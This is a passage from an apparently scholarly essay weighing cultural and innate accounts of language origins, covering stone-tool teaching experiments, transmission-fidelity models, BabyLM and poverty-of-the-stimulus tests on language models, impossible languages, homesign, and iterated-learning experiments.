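The researchers estimated the following results for the first student in a chain.

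| | Total quality of flakes | Usable flakes | Chance that a hit gives a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 13.0 | 15.8 | 3% |
| Imitation | 15.7 | 18.3 | 4% |
| Basic teaching | 15.4 | 19.6 | 6% |
| Gestural teaching | 19.8 | 21.7 | 7% |
| Verbal teaching | 23.6 | 25.2 | 10% |

Watching gave little clear advantage over studying the flakes, whereas teaching with speech nearly doubled the total quality of the flakes pupils made. Morgan and colleagues suggest that labels such as "platform angle" help because they divide the task into parts, identify the parts that matter and give pupils a way to teach others. But by the fifth person in the chain, results were similar in every condition. Teachers made fewer and less accurate remarks further along the chain. They soon stopped mentioning angles, but continued advising pupils to strike near the edge for much longer.

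Five minutes is very little time to learn a craft that can take years. Morgan and colleagues expect that practice between lessons would make the benefits last longer, but they concede that very long training might let the other groups catch up. The participants were also modern adults who already had language, even when they weren't allowed to speak, so they are an imperfect substitute for early humans.

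"Verbal teaching" in this experiment also allowed gestures. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested speech and gesture separately and found that people taught by speech alone did worse than people taught by gesture alone or by both together. They conclude that speech probably did not evolve for teaching toolmaking. Together, the experiments suggest that language is a useful addition to demonstration but not a replacement for it.

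The results may help explain why Oldowan tools hardly changed for about 700,000 years, until the more regular Acheulean tools appeared around 1.7 million years ago. Morgan and colleagues suggest that the earlier toolmakers learned mainly by watching, so improvements disappeared faster than they could spread. Acheulean toolmakers would then have had at least basic teaching and perhaps a simple protolanguage. This argument requires pointing, correction and a few labels, not a full grammar, so if they are right, the cultural process began long before anyone needed Merge.

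Brain evidence is consistent with a link between tools and language but does not show which came first. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* reports that making Acheulean tools activates brain regions closely linked to language and requires a more complex sequence of actions than making Oldowan flakes. A defender of the innate account could reply that toolmaking and language both depend on an inborn capacity for structure.

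### How copying errors break a chain

A simple calculation shows why accurate copying matters so much. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p* and then teaches one other person, and that the chain ends at the first failure. Let *L* be the average number of attempts, including the one that fails. The first attempt always happens, and with probability *p* it succeeds and the chain continues as if it had just started, so *L* = 1 + *pL*, which gives *L* = 1/(1 − *p*).

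With a success rate of 0.90, the chain therefore lasts an average of 10 attempts. At 0.95 it lasts 20, and at 0.99 it lasts 100. The average length doubles each time the failure rate halves.

For a ratchet to work, a skill must also survive until someone improves it. If that takes 50 successful copies in a row, and each copy succeeds with probability *p*, the skill's chance of surviving is *p*⁵⁰. This is about 0.5% when *p* is 0.90, 8% when it is 0.95 and 61% when it is 0.99. Small gains in copying fidelity could therefore have a large effect even if people became no more inventive. Lewis and Laland, who also worked on the stone-tool experiment, argued in 2012 that transmission fidelity is the key to cumulative culture.

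Complicated skills are especially easy to lose. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, used a 14-step process to make bone-tipped arrows. If a learner gets each step right 99% of the time and a mistake at any step spoils the arrow, the chance of copying the whole process is 0.99¹⁴, or about 87%. A chain of learners, each copying the last, would then fail in fewer than eight attempts on average. Language could help by making each step clearer and by letting a teacher spot and correct a mistake before the pupil passes it on.

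Real skills, however, rarely depend on a single chain. If each expert teaches *b* learners, and each learner succeeds with probability *p*, an expert leaves *b* × *p* successors on average. The number of experts grows if this average is above one and shrinks if it is below. With two learners per expert and a success rate of 0.4, 100 experts dwindle to about one after 20 generations. With a success rate of 0.6, they grow to about 3,800, provided there are enough learners. A culture can therefore survive quite poor copying if enough people try to learn, which makes population size important.

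### How many people a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a model to work out how important it is. In each generation, *N* learners try to copy the most skilled person in the group. The most common result is a copy that falls short by an amount α (alpha). Results vary around this level, and β (beta) measures how widely, so a few learners surpass the expert through luck or experiment. Henrich showed that the group's average skill changes in each generation by

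Δ*z* = −α + β(ε + ln *N*),

where ε is a constant of about 0.577 and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the usual loss in copying. The second grows with the population because the best result in a large group tends to be better than the best in a small one, and everyone in the next generation copies the best. Mistakes can therefore help, as long as they vary and people can recognise success.

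Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel out, which happens at a critical population of

*N** = e^(α/β − ε).

A group needs about 83 learners to keep the skill from declining if α is five times β, and about 616 if α is seven times β. With α = 5 and β = 1, average skill falls by about 0.5 per generation in a group of 50 and rises by about 0.9 in a group of 200.

In the model, better teaching mainly lowers α. If language reduced the ratio of α to β from seven to five, a group of 100 could maintain a skill that would otherwise need more than 600 learners. But language might also reduce β by making everyone copy in the same way, which would raise the critical population. Language helps most when it makes ordinary copying more accurate without discouraging occasional experiments.

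Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tools, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At one site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by 15 to one 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Henrich estimated that about 4,000 people lived on the island, of whom perhaps 800 would be learning any one skill. He argued that isolation had left too few learners to maintain the hardest techniques. He thought a harsh climate was a poor explanation because people in colder Tierra del Fuego used bows, nets and sewn canoes.

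Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the example. Children in small societies often learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert, and in simulations where everyone copied a parent or followed the majority, skill did not depend on population size. They also argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Those points were easy to make, and Tasmanians kept making harder things, such as baskets and bark canoes. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes, only two linked it to more complex culture, while several of the others linked complexity to environmental risk.

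Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If only a fraction *q* of learners copies the best expert and the rest copy their parents, the average change becomes *q* times the original expression. Progress is slower, but the critical population stays the same unless nobody copies the expert. They also cite evidence that people often learn from their parents first and then switch to someone more successful. Finally, they object that most of the negative studies counted the people in a group, whereas the theory concerns the number who share knowledge, which may be much larger when groups are in contact.

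The reply answers much of the criticism of the model, but it assumes that children copy their parents perfectly. If children also copy their parents imperfectly, the critical population should be larger. The evidence from real societies remains unsettled. Researchers could blame almost any failed prediction on a miscount of the people in contact with one another, so they need to measure contact between groups before they test the theory.

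The evidence from Tasmania is the weakest part of the case for the cultural account, and Henrich and colleagues maintain that little in the theory depends on it. Laboratory studies give the account better support. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that cumulative culture is more likely in larger or partially connected groups and with teaching or language. It can occur even when nobody understands why an improvement works, as long as people copy successful solutions.

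### If other animals have culture, why only us?

The main objection to the cultural account is that it may not explain why humans accumulate so much more knowledge than other animals. Many animals learn from one another, and some improve on what they learn. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* notes that homing routes improve over successive generations of pigeons, and reproduces the effect with simple artificial agents that have no sophisticated communication. If accumulation starts this easily, something else must explain why it went further in humans, and a supporter of the innate account can say that it is Merge.

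Cumulative culture may be hard to start because its early stages bring too little benefit. A large brain needs a lot of energy, and the ability to learn from others is of little use when others know little worth learning. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* calls this barrier a "fitness valley". In its simulations, when most individuals already learned from others at the start, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once transmission fidelity exceeded 0.85. When nearly all of them began by learning alone, which is more realistic, fidelity had to be close to perfect. The modellers admit that these figures may be too high because their assumptions were unfavourable to social learning. Still, the result would explain why cumulative culture is rare, and why a species with some social learning has a better chance of developing more.

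It does not explain how our ancestors crossed the valley. Morgan and colleagues suggest that stone tools were hard enough to justify teaching but not so hard that teaching usually failed. Other apes' tools may be too easy, too hard, or too unimportant to their survival. *The origins of language in teaching* similarly proposes that language evolved to help people pass on practices they had created themselves. A changing climate is a less convincing cause, because it should have favoured learned communication in other primates too.

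Arnon and colleagues think language needed several capacities that evolved separately and for different reasons, and they reject any single-cause explanation. These capacities include the ability to learn new sounds, the ability to learn structured systems and a strong drive to share information. Songbirds, bats and elephants can learn new sounds, for example, but nonhuman animals rarely show a comparable drive to share information.

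The gene *FOXP2* illustrates how old parts can acquire new uses. Damage to one copy made it hard for members of a British family to coordinate the movements of speech. But other mammals, birds, reptiles and fish also have versions of the gene, and reducing its activity in part of a young zebra finch's brain interferes with learning to sing. Two changes in the human version arose after our lineage split from chimpanzees and before it split from Neanderthals.

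As people learned and used a language, they made it more systematic. Researchers study this process through iterated learning, in which one learner's output becomes the next learner's input. More complex communication in turn favoured people who were better at learning it. Genes and culture could then have reinforced each other, with both contributing throughout.

This is the most plausible answer to the objection, because it explains why other species have parts of the human package but not all of it. It is also harder to test than a theory with one cause, since almost any new finding can be added as another factor. And it makes the account less purely cultural, because humans needed some inherited advantages to begin accumulating knowledge, even if these were small and didn't include a ready-made grammar.

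### What the account predicts for machines

If the cultural account is right, a machine's ability should depend on how much accumulated knowledge it can access and how well it can absorb it. Grammar should matter mainly because it lets the machine learn from what people have written. Two models that write equally fluent sentences could differ greatly in what they can do if one had learned from medical textbooks and engineering manuals and the other only from small talk. Ability should improve as the machine takes in more knowledge, rather than jump in every area when it masters grammar.

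Ability should also be strongest where people have written down what they know, including the steps of their reasoning, and weaker where they usually teach by demonstration. Cataldo and colleagues' result suggests that a machine trained only on text would be worse at stone knapping than at the history of stone tools.

The versions of the account differ on how much a machine could learn. Tomasello's view implies that a system that cannot share goals and attention with people may miss part of what they are trying to teach. Heyes's view gives more reason for optimism, because it implies that a powerful general learner could acquire specialised ways of thinking from its surroundings. She explicitly agrees with deep learning researchers about the power of such learners. Henrich's model focuses on the number of learners and the contact between them, so it applies less to a single machine than to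 many machines that learn from one another.

The cultural account needs an independent measure of how well a network can absorb the knowledge in its training text. Otherwise, supporters could explain any failure by saying the network had not absorbed enough. A fair test would keep the network and its command of grammar the same while changing the knowledge in the text, or keep the text the same while changing the network's capacity to learn.

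The cultural account allows for thresholds. Both Henrich's model and the arithmetic of copying have a critical point, below which a skill dies out and above which it can spread or improve. But that point determines whether a population can build up knowledge. A machine trained on human text can benefit from that knowledge without crossing the threshold itself.

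## Whether grammar can arise without an inborn grammar faculty

Language models provide good evidence about whether a learner with no language faculty could pick up grammar from people who already use it. But because they train on languages that people had already made, they provide little evidence about whether grammar could have begun among people who had no language to learn from.

### What a language model can prove

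The case for an inborn faculty rests largely on the poverty of the stimulus, the argument that children know more grammar than their input could have taught them. The standard example is the English yes/no question. "The boy who is singing can dance" contains two auxiliary verbs, "is" and "can". Speakers make it a question by moving "can" to the front, as in "Can the boy who is singing dance?" A child who moved the first auxiliary instead would say "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Simple sentences such as "The boy can dance" fit both rules. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which the sentences that distinguish the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children. Yet children mostly follow the right rule by age five, and Chomsky concluded that they never consider the wrong one.

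A child who hears two million words a year, in sentences of five words, could still hear up to 400 of the rare, telling sentences in that time. But nobody can tell by intuition how many examples a learner needs, or whether other sentences give indirect clues. Researchers can use a language model to investigate both questions.

In 2022, Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman set out how language models can test the claim that a learner must either see a certain kind of sentence or have inborn help to learn a construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models* explains the reasoning. Researchers delete every such sentence from a body of text, train a new model on what remains, and test it. If the model learns the construction anyway, the deleted sentences were not necessary, and their absence from children's input no longer shows that children need inborn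 help. This result shows that some learner can learn the construction without those sentences, but not that children learn it the same way.

In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied how language models learn phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They trained models on roughly as much language as a child might hear, with all such phrases removed. The models still learned the construction better than altered versions of it, such as ones with the words in a different order. Further deletions from the training text suggested that the models had generalised from more common related phrases like "a few days".

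For a language model to show that grammar can be learned without an inborn faculty, it has to meet three conditions. First, it must not make up for the missing sentences with an advantage that children lack, such as far more text. Second, it must not have a grammatical bias of its own, which is hard to rule out. A transformer's attention mechanism, for instance, is good at linking words that are far apart, which might act as such a bias. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen found in experiments that several older kinds of network had no general preference for rules based on nested structure. Third, the model should learn the rule itself, not a shortcut that happens to give the same answers. To check this, researchers look for grammatical information in the network's internal activity, alter it, and see whether the output changes as it should.

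A model's failure to learn a rule from as many words as a child hears is weaker evidence than success, because the text may contain too little information to learn the rule, or the model may be a worse learner than a child.

### Learning from a child's share of words

Commercial models do not meet the first condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year, which adds up to 20 to 70 million by age ten. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), or roughly 200,000 to 750,000 times as much. The fluency of such models therefore does not show that grammar can be learned from what a child hears.

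The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, is meant to close this gap. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the 2026 round keeps both limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

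*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the leading entries from the first three rounds with other small models. The best score was 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and the majority choice of a group is right 96% of the time. Ten times as much text raised the best score by only five points, so most of the learning happened within the first 10 million words.

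Progress has also slowed. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no entry in the 100-million-word track beat the previous year's winner on the language tasks. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes a system built for the 2026 round that learns how to divide words into parts. It scores 78.2% on BLiMP, against 74.7% for a standard model trained on the same text.

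Even these models have advantages over a child. Only a third of the training text for the model that scored 86% came from the BabyLM collection. Another third came from educational web pages, and the rest from Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages written by a much larger language model. Only about a tenth of the training text was speech to children. Models are also trained on the same text repeatedly. The rules now allow ten passes, or a billion words in the larger track, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

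BLiMP mostly covers ordinary grammar, which is plentiful in any text. Yang and colleagues built a harder test around four constructions that feature in arguments for inborn grammar:

- **Yes/no questions:** moving the correct auxiliary, as in the example above.
- **Islands:** phrases from which a question word cannot move. "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is acceptable, but "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is not.
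- **Binding:** the rule that allows "The boy said the girl likes herself" but not "The boy said the girl likes himself".
- ***Wanna*:** "Who do you want to laugh?" cannot become "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained transformers on text that was about three-quarters transcribed speech, after removing the sentences that directly demonstrate these rules. The table shows the transformers' accuracy, where guessing would score 50%, next to figures from earlier studies of children.

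| | 10 million words, direct examples removed | 50 million words, direct examples removed | 100 million words, nothing removed | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 78% to 93% (ages 4 to 5) |
| Yes/no questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 80% (about age 5) |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 89% (age 6) |
| *Wanna* | 78% | 85% | 92% | no comparable figure |

The children spoke or acted out sentences, so the last column is only a rough guide. At 10 million words, the models beat chance on all four constructions without direct examples, though only barely on two. Restoring the examples made no consistent difference, which weakens the assumption that learners depend on them. But the models learned more slowly than children, and they did not improve with more text on yes/no questions, Chomsky's own example.

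Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a much larger model, which did not have this difficulty and scored over 90% on every part of the test. So a network can learn even the yes/no rule without an inborn grammar, given enough text. It is unclear how much text is enough, and a commercial model's training text probably includes linguistics papers that discuss these examples.

Yang and colleagues also tried building biases into small models. One version was told which words in a sentence depend on which, to mimic a child's possible inborn knowledge of sentence structure. It did best on general grammar tests and improved on binding and yes/no questions, but not on islands. Another version did improve on islands, after training first on strings of nested brackets and starting with a short memory that gradually lengthened. No single bias closed the gap with children. This is a problem for the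 view that one inborn principle is enough, though other ways of building it in might succeed.

Some constructions look even harder to learn. In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on sentences like "Who did you say that loves Sue?", which most English speakers reject, although they accept "Who did you say loves Sue?". Children get almost no evidence about this difference. In one sample of 11,308 remarks to children, "that" never appeared before a missing subject, and it appeared only twice in any question of this type. Seven of the models usually favoured the wrong continuation, including GPT-2, a 2019 model whose training text equals about 730 years of human experience. Only a Llama model trained on some nine trillion tokens did better than chance.

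This test may understate how much grammar the models have learned. It compares the probabilities of two different words in the same position, such as the verb "are" and the noun "scientists". A model that has partly learned the rule might still assign a higher probability to "are" because it is a far more common word.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that small models have neither refuted nor confirmed the poverty of the stimulus. That seems right for the hardest constructions, but for ordinary grammar the models have made an inborn grammar look much less necessary. Children clearly bring something that lets them learn faster, but it need not be specific to grammar. They can see what people are talking about, ask for things and get a response. No single one of these is essential, since blind children also learn to talk, but models trained on text have none of them.

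### Languages that people cannot learn

Some linguists reject the whole comparison because they say language models can learn too much. Human languages appear to share limits. For example, none seems to form a negative by placing a word after the third word of every sentence, although the rule is simple. Chomsky and others attribute these limits to the language faculty and call languages that break them impossible. People can work out some of the rules of such languages as puzzles, but Bolhuis and colleagues cite brain scans in which a network including Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to these rules than to real grammar. They argue that if a language model learns impossible languages as easily as real ones, studying it reveals nothing about how children learn.

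Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission*. They altered the sentences of the BabyLM collection to create artificial languages and trained copies of GPT-2 on each. In some languages they shuffled the words, either at random or by a fixed rule that depended on sentence length. In others they reversed all or part of each sentence. In a third group they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural, placing it four words after the verb instead of directly after it.

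The researchers measured learning by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely options. For each language, they trained five models with different random starting points and tested them on 10,000 sentences during training. Clear differences appeared after about 500 steps. Random shuffling was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed shuffles, and English was easier than either. Models also learned the natural position of the verb marker better than the one that required counting.

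Jeffrey Bowers objected in 2025 that randomly shuffled English has no structure and so is not even an impossible language. According to Bolhuis and colleagues, he found little or no difference for the artificial languages that did have structure, and attributed any remaining difference to their general complexity rather than to anything linguistic. His objection to random shuffling is fair, but it does not apply to the fixed shuffles, which follow a rule and were still harder to learn than English.

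In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) extended the experiment to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. They altered each in six ways, which gave 54 comparisons between a real language and an artificial one. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of them, close to the 27 expected by chance (*p* = 0.892). In most cases the two learning curves nearly coincided.

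The results differed widely between the alterations, which the total does not show. When the researchers swapped neighbouring words, the real language was easier in eight of the nine cases. It was easier in only two of the nine when they reversed whole sentences, and also in only two when they exchanged the first and third words.

Full reversal is a poor example of an impossible language, because it leaves every phrase intact and, on Chomsky's account, the structures that Merge builds have no word order. Kallini and colleagues themselves noted that reversed English might be syntactically plausible, although it would disrupt how words like "himself" refer back. But leaving reversal out is not enough to support their conclusion, because the real language is then easier in 26 of 45 comparisons, which could still easily happen by chance. A better reason for caution is that counting wins gives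 trivial differences the same weight as large ones. Exchanging two words at the start of a sentence, for example, leaves most of it unchanged and should make little difference to any learner.

The two teams also used different text, tokenization methods and training settings. Ziv and colleagues reply that a sound measure of how easily models learn should not depend on such details. On present evidence, GPT-2 learns thoroughly scrambled languages less easily than real ones, but it does not consistently learn the kinds of rules that human languages use more easily than other kinds. Both teams used a small, old design, and larger models may behave differently.

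Defenders of language models also face two requirements that seem to conflict. The networks should find human languages easier to learn if they are good models of human learners, but they must have no inborn bias toward human grammar if they are to refute the claim that people need inborn grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both can hold only if the networks' preference comes from something more general, such as a tendency to find compact patterns. One possible explanation is that words that help predict each other usually stand close together in real languages, and shuffling separates them.

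If Ziv and colleagues are right, GPT-2 has no built-in preference for human languages. That makes it a poor model of a child, but a better candidate for showing that grammar can arise without an inborn grammar faculty, because whatever grammar it learns cannot have come from such a preference. Critics who accept this cannot also argue that a hidden human-like bias explains the networks' success.

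### Grammar where there was none

Even conclusive proof that a language model can learn grammar without an inborn grammar faculty would not explain how grammar began. Every sentence a model is trained on was written by someone who already had a language. People who have had to invent a language had no such sentences to learn from, so they provide the best evidence of how grammar begins.

Most deaf children have hearing parents. Some of these children cannot make use of speech and meet nobody who signs, so they invent gesture systems, called homesign, to communicate with their families. In a 1998 study, Susan Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander compared four such children in the United States with four in Taiwan. Both groups combined gestures into sentences, with regular patterns in which elements they included and how they ordered them. They could also express more than one proposition in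 a sentence. The children's systems resembled one another more than they resembled their own mothers' gestures, so the children had not simply copied their mothers.

The structure of homesign also did not depend on the signers being well understood. Emily Carrigan and Marie Coppola tested how well mothers of adult homesigners in Nicaragua understood their children's descriptions of simple events. Deaf users of American Sign Language who had never met the homesigners understood the descriptions better than the mothers did. This is some of the best evidence that people bring a tendency toward structure to communication, because neither a language to imitate nor a skilled partner can explain the structure of homesign.

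However, homesign has a small vocabulary and a much simpler grammar than an established sign language, and it usually disappears with its inventor. Nicaragua provides an example of what happens when homesigners meet. Until the 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. A new school for special education opened in Managua in 1977, and a vocational school followed a few years later. Teachers tried to teach the pupils Spanish, with little success, but the children began to develop a shared sign language in the playground and on the buses. Younger children then learned it from older ones and changed it as they did so.

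Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek reported one of these changes in 2004. They asked people to describe a cartoon in which a cat that has swallowed a bowling ball rolls down a street. Hearing Nicaraguans who gestured as they spoke showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement, as the event looks. The first group of pupils to enter the school mostly did the same. Later pupils mostly used one sign for rolling and then another for going down.

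Separate signs resemble the event less, but signers can reuse them. Someone with a sign for "roll" and a sign for "down" can combine either with other signs to describe events nobody has described before. The younger children had not seen adults do this consistently, so they were adding structure that was missing from the signing they learned from. The older signers still used the language but largely kept their earlier habits. Age therefore seems to matter, as does having something to learn from, since lone homesigners do not get this far in a lifetime.

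New languages develop some kinds of structure before others. A sign language arose over about three generations among the Al-Sayyid Bedouin, a community in southern Israel with a high rate of inherited deafness. In 2005, Wendy Sandler, Irit Meir and colleagues found that its second generation of signers already had a consistent word order, with the verb last. But in later work they found that the language had been slow to develop a fixed set of meaningless handshapes and movements, which older sign languages combine into signs as spoken languages combine sounds into words.

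Both sides can cite these cases as support. They fit the cultural account because the grammar grew over successive groups of learners, and no individual invented all of it. Supporters of the innate account can answer that if people are born with Merge, then homesigners and Nicaraguan pupils already had it, and successive groups developed a way to express it. New sign languages can therefore show how quickly people build a grammar together, but not whether they could do so without an inborn language faculty.

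### Codes invented in the laboratory

In laboratory experiments, researchers can vary the conditions under which structure appears. In 2008, Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith ran an iterated-learning experiment in which people learned an "alien language" that named 27 pictures. The pictures combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement, and their original names were random strings of syllables. Each participant studied the names of about half the pictures and then had to name all 27. Their answers became the language that the next participant learned, through ten generations.

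The names became easier to learn, but at first this was because one word came to cover many pictures, which made the names less useful. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally ended up with the name "tuge". The researchers then repeated the experiment but removed duplicate names before passing the rest on, so that a word could not spread to several pictures. This time, the names developed structure. In one chain, the beginning of a word came to indicate the colour, the middle the shape and the end the movement. A participant who had learned these parts could name a new picture. Nobody had set out to design such a system, and most participants did not realise that they were naming pictures they had not seen before.

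Structure in these experiments seems to arise because a language has to be simple enough to learn from a few examples and still keep different meanings apart. Kirby, Smith and colleagues tested this in 2015 by having pairs of people use the names to communicate. When the same pair kept playing, they had time to memorise the names, which stayed distinct but unrelated, whereas the language became systematic when a new pair learned it at each generation. Limor Raviv, Antje Meyer and Shiri Lev-Ari found in 2019 that new learners are not always necessary, since small groups without any turnover also developed systematic names if the number of things to name kept growing.

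All these participants already spoke a language, so they may have carried over its habits. Neural networks avoid that problem. In a typical experiment, a "speaker" network receives the features of an object and sends a string of symbols, from which a "listener" network has to identify the object. The symbols start out meaningless, and the training program adjusts both networks to make correct identification more likely.

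The networks usually succeed at the task, but often with codes that are not much like a language. Satwik Kottur and colleagues reported in 2017 that, when their networks had plenty of symbols, one of them in effect gave each of 64 objects its own code word. The networks developed symbols for single features, such as a colour or a shape, only after the researchers cut the vocabulary and removed one network's memory of earlier turns. Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2019 that networks gave the most common objects the longest messages, whereas people tend to shorten common words. The training did not penalise long messages, so there was no pressure to shorten them.

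Later experiments suggest that transmission helps structure emerge. Fushan Li and Michael Bowling regularly replaced the listener with an untrained one and found that the speaker's code became more structured. Chaabouni and colleagues found in 2020 that networks did not need a structured code to describe new combinations of features, but that new listeners learned structured codes more easily.

These results make the start of grammar less mysterious, because the structure emerged without planning. But the structure is simple. A code that combines a word for "red" with a word for "circle" needs only a few slots, not phrases inside phrases or words that listeners must interpret in a different place from where they hear them. These experiments do not yet explain the step from such a code to full grammar, which is the step that supporters of Merge most want explained.

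### How transmission magnifies a weak bias

Kirby, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths showed in 2007 that iterated learning can also turn a very weak inborn preference into a feature shared by nearly all languages. This weakens the argument that such shared features are evidence of strong inborn preferences.

For example, suppose that a language can be of type A or type B, and that each learner hears two sentences from one teacher. Each sentence has a 0.9 probability of fitting the teacher's type and a 0.1 probability of fitting the other. Learners choose the type that best explains what they heard. If one sentence fits A and the other fits B, the evidence is balanced, and learners choose A because of a slight inborn preference. Before they hear anything, they consider A 51% likely.

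A learner whose teacher speaks A switches to B only if both sentences mislead, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A learner whose teacher speaks B switches to A if at least one sentence misleads, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. In the long run, the share of A settles where switches in the two directions balance:

share of A = 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 0.95.

A 51% preference for A therefore leads 95% of chains to end up with A. Even if every chain starts with B, about 85% will have A after ten generations. A stronger preference changes nothing unless it can override two sentences that both point to B, which here would take a prior preference of almost 99%. Someone who saw only the final result could not tell whether learners had slightly preferred A or had been almost unable to learn B.

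This depends on how people choose. If learners instead picked each type in proportion to how likely it seemed, the long-run share of A would be 51%, the same as the inborn preference, as Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007. Real learners probably fall somewhere in between. Some evidence suggests that children are closer to always picking the likelier type. Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport found in 2005 that children who heard an artificial language with inconsistent grammar tended to make it regular, while adults were more likely to reproduce the inconsistency.

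The calculation also bears on the dispute over impossible languages. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in how easily people learn languages could grow over generations, so a fair test would pass each language through a chain of learners rather than train one model on it. But transmission can magnify a preference only if it points the same way each time, and GPT-2's preferences in their experiment mostly did not.

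### Sufficient for some learner, but not a history

Language models can acquire most of a human grammar without inheriting one, so an inborn grammar is not logically necessary. Much of the case for the innate account once rested on the claim that it was. This does not establish how people came to have grammar, because a species could evolve special machinery for a task that a general learner can also do, particularly if the machinery lets its young learn from a thousandth of the data or less.

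The speed at which children learn language and the inventions of homesigners both suggest that people inherit some help. That help might be Merge, or it might be a combination of good memory for sequences, a drive to communicate and a preference for simple patterns, which learners turned into grammar over many generations. The second possibility requires less evolutionary change, and the experiments on transmission show part of how it could work, but nobody has yet shown that it can produce nested phrases from nothing.

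A direct test would let networks with no built-in grammar and no exposure to human text communicate about a rich world over many generations, and see whether they develop nesting of unlimited depth. If they did, it would show that grammar can arise, as well as be learned, without a language faculty. Even then, evidence about what happened in human ancestors would have to come from genes, brains and living children.

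## Whether mastering grammar brings general thought with it

A theory of grammar can be right about Merge without explaining intelligence, but the innate account holds that grammar also made general thought possible. If it did, a system that gains grammar should begin to reason about almost anything, and a person who loses grammar should lose much of that ability. Researchers can test the first prediction with language models and the second with people who have lost their language or never learned a conventional one.

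### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two abilities that people usually have together. Formal competence is knowing a language's rules and patterns, for example that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" is right and "the dogs in my bedroom is asleep" is wrong. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. Meaning falls partly under each, because working out what a sentence means from its words is formal and knowing what dogs and bedrooms are like is functional.

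Fluency does not guarantee the ability to reason, although we tend to assume it does because fluent people can nearly always reason. Mahowald and colleagues show this by comparing how successive systems completed the phrase "The meaning of life is". An older kind of network, built eight years before GPT-2, produced "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction" and then became incoherent. GPT-2 produced correct English, with verbs that agreed with their subjects, but its answer included "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which means very little. GPT-3 and GPT-4 gave answers that a person might have written. GPT-2's grammar was already good, so most of the later improvement was in making sense.

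Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, imagines the extreme case of a "fluent idiot" that speaks idiomatic English but understands nothing. When someone asks why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. GPT-2 came close to this. Later models could show the same gap between fluency and understanding on a smaller scale. For example, they recognised the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics must be too.

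Mahowald and colleagues judged that the language models of their day reasoned unevenly. That judgment no longer holds for the best models, which developers have since trained intensively on reasoning. But the early models still matter for the innate account because they used language fluently before they could reason reliably.

### The order in which models learn

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, tracked the two abilities through training. They tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies during training. The models ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and the team tested each at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens. Two benchmarks covered grammar, including BLiMP, the test of paired sentences used in the BabyLM Challenge. Six others covered school science, everyday physics, social situations and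 common sense. Grammar scores levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the way through training. Scores on the other benchmarks kept rising long afterwards, and the three smallest models did no better than chance on many of them.

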